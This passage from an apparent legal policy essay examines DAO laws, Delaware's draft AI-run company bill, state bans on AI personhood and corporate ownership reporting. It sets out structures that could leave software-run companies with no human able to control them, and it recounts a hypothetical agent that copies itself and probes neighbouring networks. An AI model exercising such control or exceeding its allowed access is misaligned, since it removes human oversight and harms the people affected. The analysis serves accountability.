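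Utah took a different approach in 2023 by creating a separate kind of entity for DAOs. Its law focuses on what outsiders need, requiring a DAO to publish its code, explain its rules in plain language, and provide a way to contact it and resolve disputes. These requirements would help the tenant with the mistranslated lease more than a nominal member would. She may not care who holds the tokens, but she wants to know where to send her complaint and whether somebody will pay.

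However, a human contact is a much weaker safeguard than a human controller, because someone who receives legal papers for a DAO does not need any power to change what it does. Wyoming requires both, so a DAO there must keep a registered agent in the state and remain under human control. The registered agent would be the first to learn of a lawsuit but could only forward the papers.

Counting the DAOs registered in these places would not show how many are run by software. A Wyoming company gets "DAO" in its name by filing a form, and its members may be three friends who vote on every decision. A company that follows an AI system's every instruction may look like any other LLC.

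Wyoming's human-control rule is easy to avoid because the DAO statute expressly does not affect an LLC that does not choose to become a DAO. The founder of the translation business loses very little by keeping an ordinary LLC, since its operating agreement can already direct the company to follow her software. Her LLC would not have to disclose its smart contracts or declare how much of its management is algorithmic, and no provision would dissolve it for lack of a human controller. Bayern's zero-member argument is also available there, because the ordinary LLC act does not list the 90-day rule among those an operating agreement cannot change.

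In some places, DAO laws let a company operate without a human manager, but they are a poor route to a company with no people at all. The 2021 version of Wyoming's law was the most promising, but the legislature closed the gap within a year. Someone who wants a company with nobody in it would do better to form an ordinary LLC than a DAO.

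## What would Delaware's artificial intelligence company allow?

Delaware's 2026 draft bill would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company, the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC). The AIC itself would own property and make contracts. Every AIC would need exactly one member and would dissolve when it had none, so a founder could not follow Bayern's proposal of simply leaving the company without an owner.

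### From resolution to draft

In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7. According to BillTrack50's summary, it directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a *regulatory sandbox* for AI agents, with a focus on corporate governance. A sandbox lets businesses try something new under official supervision, with temporary exemptions from some rules. Delaware News, the state's press service, announced that the Commission would draft legislation by January 2026.

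The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that it had formed a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, while the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set up a separate group to investigate a structure. The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. It is unclear whether any company asked for it. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that in April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a stablecoin, a type of cryptocurrency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

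*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. Its supporters expect the legislature to consider it in 2027, and its terms may change before then. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### A trial with an end date

One part of the draft creates the sandbox, and the other, the Artificial Intelligence Company Act, creates the AIC. During the trial, nobody can form an AIC without a committee's approval.

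The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Only an entity formed in Delaware could apply, so the founder of the translation business would first have to form an LLC there. The LLC would then apply and become the AIC's member. It would describe the risks to customers and the public, explain how it would wind down the test, and swear that it was technically able to shut off the agent.

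It could also list state laws and licensing rules it wanted to be exempt from. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse an exemption, and criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict which exemptions companies would request.

Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment. Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 July 2027 and the sandbox opens six months later, the latest date the draft allows. The sandbox would then close on 1 July 2030, the day the Act expires. An AIC registered on 1 January 2029 would have 18 months for its test.

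This timetable leaves two issues unresolved. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test, and the duty to write it might have expired by then. Some creditors of a dissolved AIC have three years to sue after the AIC publishes a notice, but the draft doesn't cover what happens to their claims if the Act expires first. The legislature could fix both by extending the Act or adding a clause about its expiry.

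More surprisingly, a company may test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Under a literal reading, the translation AIC could sell to law firms and property companies but not to a tenant who wanted to understand her own lease. The exclusion may be a drafting error, since the draft elsewhere includes instructions for counterparties on where to take consumer complaints and refers to benefits for "the public at large". Even if the restriction is deliberate, a tenant could lose her deposit because her landlord's company relied on a bad translation.

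Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, when the test will end, that Delaware does not endorse it, and how to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead is treated as agreeing to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business cases. A small translation firm in Lisbon owed $900 might decide that suing there was not worth the trouble.

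The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, administers the sandbox. The administrator can suspend a test and order an AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its member has broken the law or is about to. The same power covers conduct "contrary to public policy", a vague standard. The member can appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal.

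### Software as manager

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions to pursue "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. To let this software serve as a manager, the drafters expanded the definition of "person" to include an AI agent, but only "when used with respect to the manager". The agent still cannot own anything or make a contract on its own behalf.

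The manager would also be a legal agent of the company. Under the *Restatement*, a program cannot be an agent, but the draft would make it one by statute. The draft also binds the AI agent to the operating agreement. Software with no assets cannot pay damages for a breach, so in practice the remedy would be to reprogram or replace it.

Four other rules make an AIC stricter than an ordinary LLC:

- *A limited purpose.* The public certificate of formation must describe the business in reasonable detail. If the translation agent starts trading cryptocurrency, it is outside its purpose, and a court can dissolve the company.
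- *Signed records.* The agent must document every action it takes. Accepting an order, renting computing power and hiring a translator would each need a record.
- *Presumed knowledge.* The law would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.
- *Presumed intent.* The law would presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

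An AIC can have almost any lawful purpose except banking. When a reporter asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, the bill's principal drafter, the Wilmington lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, replied "fair enough", though he doubted that any company would try it. The AIC Act wouldn't rule it out, but the sandbox committee could turn the applicant down.

The draft's rules on knowledge and intent would settle whose state of mind counts when software is not deterministic, an issue the judges in *Quoine* left open. A court could ask whether the agent could have worked out, from what it had learned, that a price was 250 times too high. If so, the AIC would be presumed to have known.

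The presumption could cover a huge number of facts, including many that no human translator would think of, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive them. It might treat an AIC as knowing about an obscure court ruling that affected one clause of a lease. The drafters probably meant to let companies rebut the presumption, because they wrote "presumed" here and "deemed" in the neighbouring rule on public filings. The presumption applies only to the agent and the company, so a claimant who wants to hold the member liable must still prove what the member itself knew or should have known.

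### Who decides what?

The Delaware General Assembly draft divides the main decisions between the software and the member as follows:

| Decision | AI agent | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Run the business | Yes | Only while there is no agent |
| Pay profits to the member | Yes | Yes |
| Sue in the company's name | No | Yes |
| Change or replace the agent | No | Yes |
| Change the company's purpose | No | Yes |
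| Dissolve the company | No | Yes |

Under § 81-702, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If a law firm refuses to pay for $6,000 of translations, the agent can send reminders, but only the member can sue. The bill's sponsors describe this differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that the AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on companies run by AI and founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the plan with Delaware.

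The rule gives a human owner a useful veto, but it works badly when the member has wronged the company. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. If the member gives the AIC's customer list to a rival it also owns, the AIC has a claim that only the member can bring. A receiver appointed to wind up the company might be able to bring the claim later, but the draft doesn't address this.

Profits can go only to the member. The agent may decide when to pay them out but has no right to a share. If the agent builds up savings inside the company, the member can take any surplus that the capital rules allow, or dissolve the AIC and collect what is left after the creditors are paid.

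An operating agreement might weaken the member's position. The draft lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and the member's power to dissolve the company is not on the list. The founder could therefore try to give up that power in the agreement and require an outsider's consent for any amendment. She would then be closer to Bayern's nominal members, though the sandbox would still require her LLC to keep the technical ability to shut off the agent.

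She could not arrange for the company to continue without a member, because the rule dissolving a memberless AIC is on the list. The AIC also has no 90-day period to find a replacement. Membership ends automatically when a member dies, dissolves or becomes bankrupt, so a member's bankruptcy could end a profitable AIC. Bayern's zero-member argument depends on a gap in the uniform LLC act, which these rules close.

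### How much money must an AIC have?

The draft protects the member from the AIC's debts but expects it to put enough money into the company. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State.
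5. Its cash, including investments that it can quickly turn into cash, is at least equal to that minimum.

The draft gives no figure for the minimum. Suppose it is $25,000, and the translation AIC has $60,000 in cash, $15,000 in unpaid invoices, and software worth $10,000, for total assets of $85,000. It owes $12,000 to its cloud provider and $8,000 to translators. It also faces a lawsuit over a mistranslated lease, which its accountant expects to cost $20,000. The draft counts such *contingent* liabilities, which may or may not become debts, so the company's liabilities total $40,000.

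The AIC needs assets of more than $65,000 to meet the fourth condition, and it has $85,000. It could pay its member $15,000, which would leave assets of $70,000 and cash of $45,000. A payment of $30,000 would leave enough cash but reduce its assets to $55,000, so the draft forbids it. A member who took the $30,000 knowing it broke the rule would have to return roughly $10,000.

Much depends on the estimate for the lawsuit. If the accountant expected it to cost $5,000, the threshold would fall to $50,000 and the $30,000 payment would pass. The draft requires the valuation to be reasonable but does not require an outside auditor to check it.

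An AIC can also fail the test by spending money on its business. If the company had paid its member nothing and spent $40,000 on equipment, its assets would still be $85,000, but its cash would drop to $20,000, below the minimum. Its member would then have to add at least $5,000.

A member has less protection from liability if its AIC is not adequately capitalized. With an ordinary company, a claimant can sometimes hold the owner liable by proving that the company was only the owner's instrument or was acting as the owner's agent. Section 81-303 prevents a claimant from relying on those arguments alone while an AIC is adequately capitalized. Otherwise, the claimant can use them but still has to prove them. In either case, a member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or lets it do business that the member knows, or should know, is outside its stated purpose.

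Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that this shield seemed too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, another law professor, questions whether the AIC would give owners the protection they are supposed to get.

The text gives some support to both. The bar on instrument and agency arguments is generous to owners, but the duty to add capital could be very harsh. Under § 81-402, the member must contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and under § 81-403, a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose the AIC pays its member the permitted $15,000 and then loses the lease lawsuit for $300,000 instead of $20,000. Its liabilities are now $320,000 and its assets $70,000. To satisfy the fourth condition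 again, the member would have to contribute more than $275,000, while the member of an ordinary LLC would owe nothing.

Read this way, the capital rules would remove limited liability just when an owner needs it. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, since Section 81-303 protects members from the company's debts even "by way of contribution", and Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC to any other limited liability company. The court might decide that the member must restore only the $25,000 minimum. But the draft doesn't include this limit, and a cautious investor would want the legislature to add it.

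Even on the harsher reading, the tenant might not collect much. During the trial period the member must be an entity, so the claim for $275,000 would be against the founder's LLC. If the LLC had only $30,000, the founder would ordinarily not have to pay the rest. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the draft doesn't require them to remain so.

Insurance could fill the gap, but although the draft allows an AIC to insure its member, it doesn't require insurance for the people the AIC might harm. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says the AIC would be an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurers. Their policies cover the people who manage a company when they are sued, and an AIC would normally have no such people.

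### Could the member be a company without people?

An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, so the drafters evidently did not want chains of companies that software officially manages. But a Delaware LLC can be a member, and the draft sets no requirements about who owns or controls that LLC.

The simplest attempt to exploit this, in which the founder forms a Delaware LLC to own the AIC and then withdraws from the LLC, would probably fail. The LLC would dissolve unless a new member joined in time, and because a dissolved entity can't remain the member of an AIC, the AIC would then have to dissolve too. A memberless LLC from a state with a more favourable statute would not qualify directly, because the draft accepts only Delaware entities.

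She could add another layer, however. A memberless LLC formed under the uniform act could own a Delaware LLC, which would own the AIC. The Delaware LLC would then have a member, as the statute requires. Or she could make the AIC's member one of two Delaware LLCs that own each other. If their operating agreements required both to follow the translation agent's decisions, the agent would effectively control the member that was supposed to control it. It could decide when the AIC sued, how its own software changed and whether the company dissolved.

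Humans would still appear in the paperwork in two roles. Applicants to the sandbox must name an individual as their contact, and an individual called the "member representative" acts on the member's behalf. Neither needs the power to overrule the member, so a paid nominee could fill both roles.

The committee would be unlikely to approve such an applicant. It can demand more information, attach conditions or refuse, and the applicant must disclose any criminal convictions and lawsuits involving its key personnel. But these checks apply only in the sandbox. If the legislature later let anyone form an AIC by filing a certificate, nobody would routinely check who or what controlled the Delaware LLC. A rule like Wyoming's, requiring a natural person to be in control, would deal with the problem if it applied to the member as well as the AIC.

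### The case for a legal wrapper

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law provides, and that a ban would probably fail. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous computer networks that no court can reach if it has no legal home in the United States. An AIC would have a name, a log of its actions and money to pay claims. They describe the sandbox as a way to "pilot agentic commerce in daylight", with officials able to shut a company down.

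This argument is strongest for a program that trades from its own cryptocurrency wallet. But joining the sandbox is voluntary. A founder who wanted to avoid the courts would be unlikely to accept capital requirements and signed records, and the draft would not stop her from using an ordinary LLC instead. The trial would mostly test careful companies with good lawyers, and its results might not apply to reckless ones.

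Callahan has argued that AI agents are already making transactions with no clear party accountable when things go wrong. His example was Morgan Stanley, which he said was letting agents use stock trading platforms. But under existing law, a bank that deploys an agent in its own name is liable for what the agent does, and all the bank's assets are available to pay claims. If the bank moved the same agent into an AIC, most claimants could collect only from the AIC's assets. Any company can already limit its liability in a similar way with a subsidiary, so this isn't a decisive objection, but it shows that an AIC can reduce accountability as well as create it.

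Delaware also has a financial interest. Business taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, so even 10,000 AICs would bring in only $10 million a year, about half of one percent of what Delaware already collects in business taxes and fees. A small trial would add little revenue, and the state would benefit more from remaining the place where businesses choose to register.

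She also told the Commission that she hoped to move the AIC Act out of the sandbox and into permanent law if the tests went well. The capital test, the signed records and the member's shield would move with it because they are in the Act itself. Legislators would have to choose to keep two other protections that she and Nay emphasise, the duty to warn counterparties and the requirement to be able to shut off the agent, because those are in the sandbox chapter.

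### Congress and the secret records

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to ask for documents about the plan. TechSpot reported that he wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and that he warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

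The title of Comer's press release mentioned the "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". The complaint about transparency has a clear basis in the draft, because documents that companies submit to the sandbox would not be public records. A newspaper could not use Delaware's freedom of information law to find out what risks an applicant had described or what had gone wrong in a test. Officials could share the documents with other agencies, grand juries and foreign regulators, but the committee's members would have to keep them confidential.

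A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that companies may be more willing to report a failure if their competitors will not read about it. But the trial is meant to help the legislature decide whether AICs are safe, and the public would depend on what the committee chose to publish. The draft requires a final report but does not specify which failures it must describe. The committee could publish accounts of accidents without revealing anyone's source code.

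An injured person could learn the AIC's purpose and its member's name from its public certificate, which must disclose more than Delaware requires of an ordinary LLC. A tenant who sued could also seek records from the company itself. But participants only have to keep records of a test for two years after it ends, while some claims against a dissolved AIC can be made up to three years after it publishes a notice, so the log that would prove the tenant's case might no longer exist.

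Jenkins, who edits a blog for corporate lawyers, raises a simpler objection by asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. The draft makes owners liable if they knowingly use an AIC to break the law, but his question is harder to answer when nobody intended the harm and the company cannot pay for it.

### One business, forty companies

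Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, treats the problem as one of incentives. His paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), argues that AI entities differ from ordinary firms because they cost almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore split a business into many companies that each hold little money, which makes a capital requirement for each company much less effective.

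Suppose the translation business has $1.2 million. If it operates as a single AIC and a bad translation costs a customer $400,000, the customer can collect the full amount. If the founder splits the business into 40 AICs with $30,000 each, the customer can collect only $30,000 from the company that did the work, unless the customer can make the member contribute more. The founder loses very little, and the other 39 companies keep operating.

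The Delaware draft makes splitting more expensive than Zucca assumes. Forty AICs would owe $40,000 a year in tax and would have to keep a combined $1 million in cash, at a minimum of $25,000 each. The sandbox committee would also see all 40 applications and could ask why there were so many. But the draft does not limit how many AICs one member may own, and for a business that handles large contracts, $40,000 a year might be a cheap way to protect the rest of its money. Zucca proposes combining the liability of all companies under common control, so that the customer could also collect from the other 39.

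Second, he worries that many of these companies may use the same model. Normally, when businesses face different risks, most can still pay their debts if one fails. But if 40 AICs rely on a model that misreads the same clause in every lease, they could all fail at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca calculates that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules.

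Zucca compares the arrangement to *securitisation*, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. The rules require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has some reason to check the loans. He argues that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model can't pay. If nobody can observe how carefully the developer works, he would make it pay for all the harm caused by defects in its model.

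Larger capital reserves would not necessarily solve the problem. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A developer that halved the likelihood of a catastrophic defect, from once in 500 years to once in 1,000, might still face the same capital requirement. Zucca would judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

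The Delaware draft does not address developers. It shields the AIC's member, so a claimant can still sue the firm that built the model under ordinary law, but she would have to prove that the firm was responsible for the mistake. Zucca's argument is theoretical, and the right share for a developer would be hard to calculate. His point about splitting is more immediately useful, because Delaware could add a rule on common control before any AIC exists.

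### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It starts from a different problem, that it may be unclear how many AI systems are involved in a task. In its opening example, set in 2030, a man lets an assistant on his phone fix his slow internet connection, and the assistant creates 17 copies of itself. Some of the copies consult another company's model, while a group of cheap open-source agents probes his router and looks at nearby networks.

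If one neighbour's network stopped working, he would have trouble working out which program to blame, and some of the copies might no longer exist. An A-corp would give him a single company to pursue, which would still exist after the agents that ran it had been copied, replaced or deleted.

An AIC would do this too, since its debts stay with the company when the member changes the software. But the Delaware draft is written for a company with one identifiable agent. The operating agreement must summarise "the structure, abilities, and training of the AI agent". That is straightforward for one model but much harder for a changing group of models from several developers. The draft does not specify whether 17 copies would count as one manager or each would have to sign its own records.

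Delaware's proposal relies largely on the member, who must supply the money and can shut the company down, whereas *How to Count AIs* expects the entities themselves to "respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability". As with a memberless LLC, this would work only if developers built the software to avoid liability. Otherwise a human owner would still need to supervise it.

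## Can governments keep people in charge of companies by law?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws do not stop software from directing an ordinary LLC, because the company itself is the legal person. Some bills in other states would also forbid AI to own property or manage a company, which would address the arrangement Bayern describes more directly. But a founder who dislikes one state's rules can form her company in another, and most US states do not know who controls the companies on their registers.

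### The four laws in force

Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The same rule covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". AI was a side issue when the legislature passed the rule in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, worried mostly about groups using personhood to protect natural resources and farm animals. One of her few examples involving machines was a planned Texas brothel with robot workers, which never opened.

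Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that cover human beings and arguably corporations, so she revised it to preserve the status of any business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Idaho recognised LLCs long before then, so an LLC formed today should still qualify, but a new kind of entity, such as Delaware's proposed AIC, might not.

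Utah's law has broader wording. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories, including weather. Governmental entities include the courts and the legislature. The Utah Code (2024) also defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual". Without that phrase, a lawyer could have argued that the law denied AI only the rights of a human and still allowed it a status like a company's.

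The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not a dispute the court could decide, so it did not settle whether the law is valid.

North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in their statutes. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *H. B. No. 1361*, which became law in 2023, the word "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The bill originally denied personhood to corporations as well, but the final text counts organizations as persons. The state's list of organizations, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes LLCs.

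Under Tennessee's April 2026 law, "person" in the state's code no longer covers AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The sponsors cited companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives when they announced the bill in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). However, the summary of the enacted law mentions only the definition, not any rule about executives.

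AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four laws as bans. Liebman does not count North Dakota's, because it only defines "person" for other statutes. He seems right, and the same reasoning applies to Tennessee's. A later statute could give "person" a wider meaning for one purpose, as Delaware's draft does when it lets an AI agent be a manager.

A legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the problem when it says these laws close the question permanently. But nothing obliges a legislature to reconsider them, and the article suggests that each law should expire after ten years unless the legislature renews it.

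### Bills on property and management

Lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, and many share almost identical wording, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The Regulatory Review traces bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri to Utah's list of eleven categories. The Missouri House's *HB 721* is one of these bills.

Other sponsors worry more about who takes the blame when AI causes harm. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The bill got no further than the legislature's calendar in April, according to LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). The sponsor told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

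In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal that would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, writes that it targets people who use AI to commit crimes. Neither report mentions software running a company.

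The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them personhood, and forbid them to own property or hold office in a company. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* lists the bill as in a House committee, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. Missouri's HB 1462 is similar, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*.

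| Law or bill | Denies AI personhood | Expressly bars AI from owning property | Expressly bars AI from running a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Yes | No | No |
| North Dakota (2023) | By definition | No | No |
| Utah (2024) | Yes | No | No |
| Tennessee (2026) | By definition | No | No |
| Missouri HB 721 (bill) | Yes | No | No |
| Missouri HB 1462 (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio HB 469 (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

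### What would happen to the translation business?

Suppose the founder of the translation business keeps an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement requires it to follow the translation agent's decisions. A customer in Utah refuses to pay $6,000, and the company sues.

The customer would have to pay, even if he argued that the company is only AI in disguise and that Utah's courts are not allowed to recognise it. He could quote Bayern, who describes the technique as giving software legal personhood or "a very close surrogate of it". But Utah's definition depends on who has the legal rights and obligations, and here the company has them all. The software could not sue the company for ignoring its instructions.

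A company with no members would look more like an AI in disguise, but the company, not the AI, would still own the money. AI Frontiers likewise concludes that existing laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. In an article that Liebman cites, the legal scholar Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. It is odd policy to have both, but the text of Idaho's law allows it.

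These laws matter more for software that has no company. If an agent trades from its own cryptocurrency wallet and the assets have no legal owner, a Utah court cannot treat the agent as the owner. The laws therefore give people who deploy such software another reason to form an LLC.

Ohio's rule on property would not change much for the LLC either. It bars anyone from recognising an AI system as an entity capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. The translation agent controls the company's bank account in practice, but the rule withholds legal recognition and does not forbid software from making payments.

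The bill's next sentence attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. For the translation business, that person could be the firm that trained the model, the founder who set it up or the LLC that uses it. If a court chose the LLC, nothing would change. Read literally, however, the sentence would also attribute a pensioner's savings to the investment firm whose software manages them. A court would surely avoid that result, but the drafters should have worded the sentence to exclude it.

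The rule on management is the most likely to apply to the founder. AI systems may not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity. She has appointed nobody, because Bayern's approach uses the operating agreement instead. But a judge could decide that software whose every decision binds the company is serving in a "similar role", whatever the agreement calls it.

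The consequences are less clear. The Ohio General Assembly bill would void an AI's appointment, but it would not fine or dissolve the company. A freelancer's $900 contract might still stand, because the law on automated transactions treats the agent's acts as the company's own. The founder could also appoint her cousin as manager and have him approve whatever the agent proposes, which would be a cheaper version of the schemes with nominal members.

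The bill's liability provisions might do more. Owners would have to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare or property, and failing to do so could count as negligence. But the definition of "owner" includes companies, so an LLC that follows its software could be the owner responsible for supervising it. A claimant could also try to hold liable whoever was behind a company "intentionally undercapitalized to evade financial responsibility for damages". That would help a tenant with a $30,000 judgment against a company that the founder had deliberately left with $400. But if two shell companies owned each other, the second shell might be the only other party the tenant could hold liable.

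### Why LoPucki expects a ban to fail

A more direct law would ban companies that software controls without any human participation. LoPucki concluded in 2018 that no single government could make such a ban work. His definition covers only companies whose human creators can no longer modify the software, so it doesn't include the founder's LLC while she can still rewrite the program.

He wanted to stop such companies because he thought they would do best at crime. He borrowed another writer's example of a brokerage that would match assassins with customers and pass its fees through a series of shell companies. The company would give the software a name to do business under, while hiding that nobody was behind it.

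LoPucki also expected some harmless uses. For example, a donor might trust software to follow her instructions more faithfully than a charity's trustees would. At the time, he estimated that a computer able to run IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could cost $500,000 to $1 million. Far more capable models now cost a few dollars to use, so the price of computing is no longer a barrier.

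Most US states did not ask who owned a company when they registered it, so they could not give the police that information. LoPucki cites reporting that, over three years, shell companies made about three-quarters of the purchases of Los Angeles homes costing more than $5 million. If officials cannot trace a company to its human owner, they have little chance of detecting a company that has none.

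A company can also move its legal home to another state. Many states let an LLC do this by filing documents in both states, and the LLC keeps its contracts and property. If Ohio banned software-run companies, the translation LLC could become a Wyoming company without moving its computers.

Finally, governments earn money from registrations. LoPucki quotes Delaware's official position on proposals to disclose companies' owners, which was that the state would not support changes that "close our doors to capital formation". He expects this kind of competition to push states towards having no meaningful regulation.

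The record since 2018 only partly supports him. Wyoming competes hard for DAOs, yet in 2022 it chose to dissolve any DAO that no natural person controls. Delaware's draft would require each AIC to have a member. But neither state applies these limits to ordinary LLCs, which make up most of their business.

Competition between countries may be harder to restrain. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised technology firms a special legal framework and "unregulated" AI, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026). PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes a proposal for companies run by non-human agents. It reports that one critic called combining such companies with deregulation "programmed impunity", and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against giving them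 legal status.

Argentina has not yet enacted its president's promise into law. An opinion piece in the Buenos Aires Times (2026) also reports a sceptical reply from the programmer Maximiliano Firtman, who argues that ordinary legal entities are already non-human corporations and that AI does not need a special kind to flourish. Bayern's view is similar. If American LLCs already serve this purpose, Argentina's proposal has less to offer, but it would become more attractive if the United States began to require human control.

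### The internal affairs doctrine

Moving to a friendlier state can help a company because, under the internal affairs doctrine, other states generally leave membership, voting and managers' duties to the law of its home state. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*, the US Supreme Court explained that a company might otherwise face conflicting demands from several states.

The uniform LLC act writes the doctrine into statute. A state that has adopted the act may not refuse to register an out-of-state LLC merely because the LLC's home state has different laws. So if the founder forms a Wyoming LLC and applies to register it in a uniform-act state that forbids companies without members, that state may not reject the application because of this difference alone.

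A Wyoming LLC that sells translations in Ohio must still obey Ohio's ordinary laws. If a mistranslation costs an Ohio tenant her deposit, Wyoming's company law does not determine whether the LLC was careless.

The doctrine isn't absolute, either. California applies parts of its corporate law to out-of-state corporations that do most of their business there and have mostly Californian shareholders. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply those rules to a Delaware corporation, so the outcome of such a dispute can depend on which state's court hears it first. Ohio's HB 469 would create a similar conflict because its ban on AI managers covers any "corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", with no exception for companies formed elsewhere.

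Ohio would have a stronger position if it regulated the activity. It could require everyone who sells automated legal translations to Ohioans to have a natural person able to shut the system off. That rule would apply to a Wyoming LLC, an Ohio corporation and a sole trader, and none of them could avoid it by changing its legal home. But the state would have to write a separate rule for each type of business, or one so broad that it covered every shop with a website.

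### Who has to report a company's owners?

When LoPucki wrote his article, a bill to make American companies identify the people who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years. He thought it had little chance of passing and was too weak, because it did not require the owners to prove their identities.

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Under rules that took effect in 2024, most small companies had to give the Treasury the name, address and date of birth of every individual who owned at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it. They also had to provide an image of each individual's passport or a similar document. The public could not see the records, but the police could obtain them.

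The rules applied only briefly to American companies, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still had to report their owners, but they could leave out owners who were US persons. The Treasury made these changes through an interim rule that took effect immediately and left the Act unchanged, so it could restore the duty without a new law from Congress.

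Under the exemption, a Wyoming LLC run by software with no human boss would not have to file a report, but an Argentine company run by the same software would have to if it registered to do business in Ohio, unless another exemption applied. The report would be due within 30 days of the registration taking effect.

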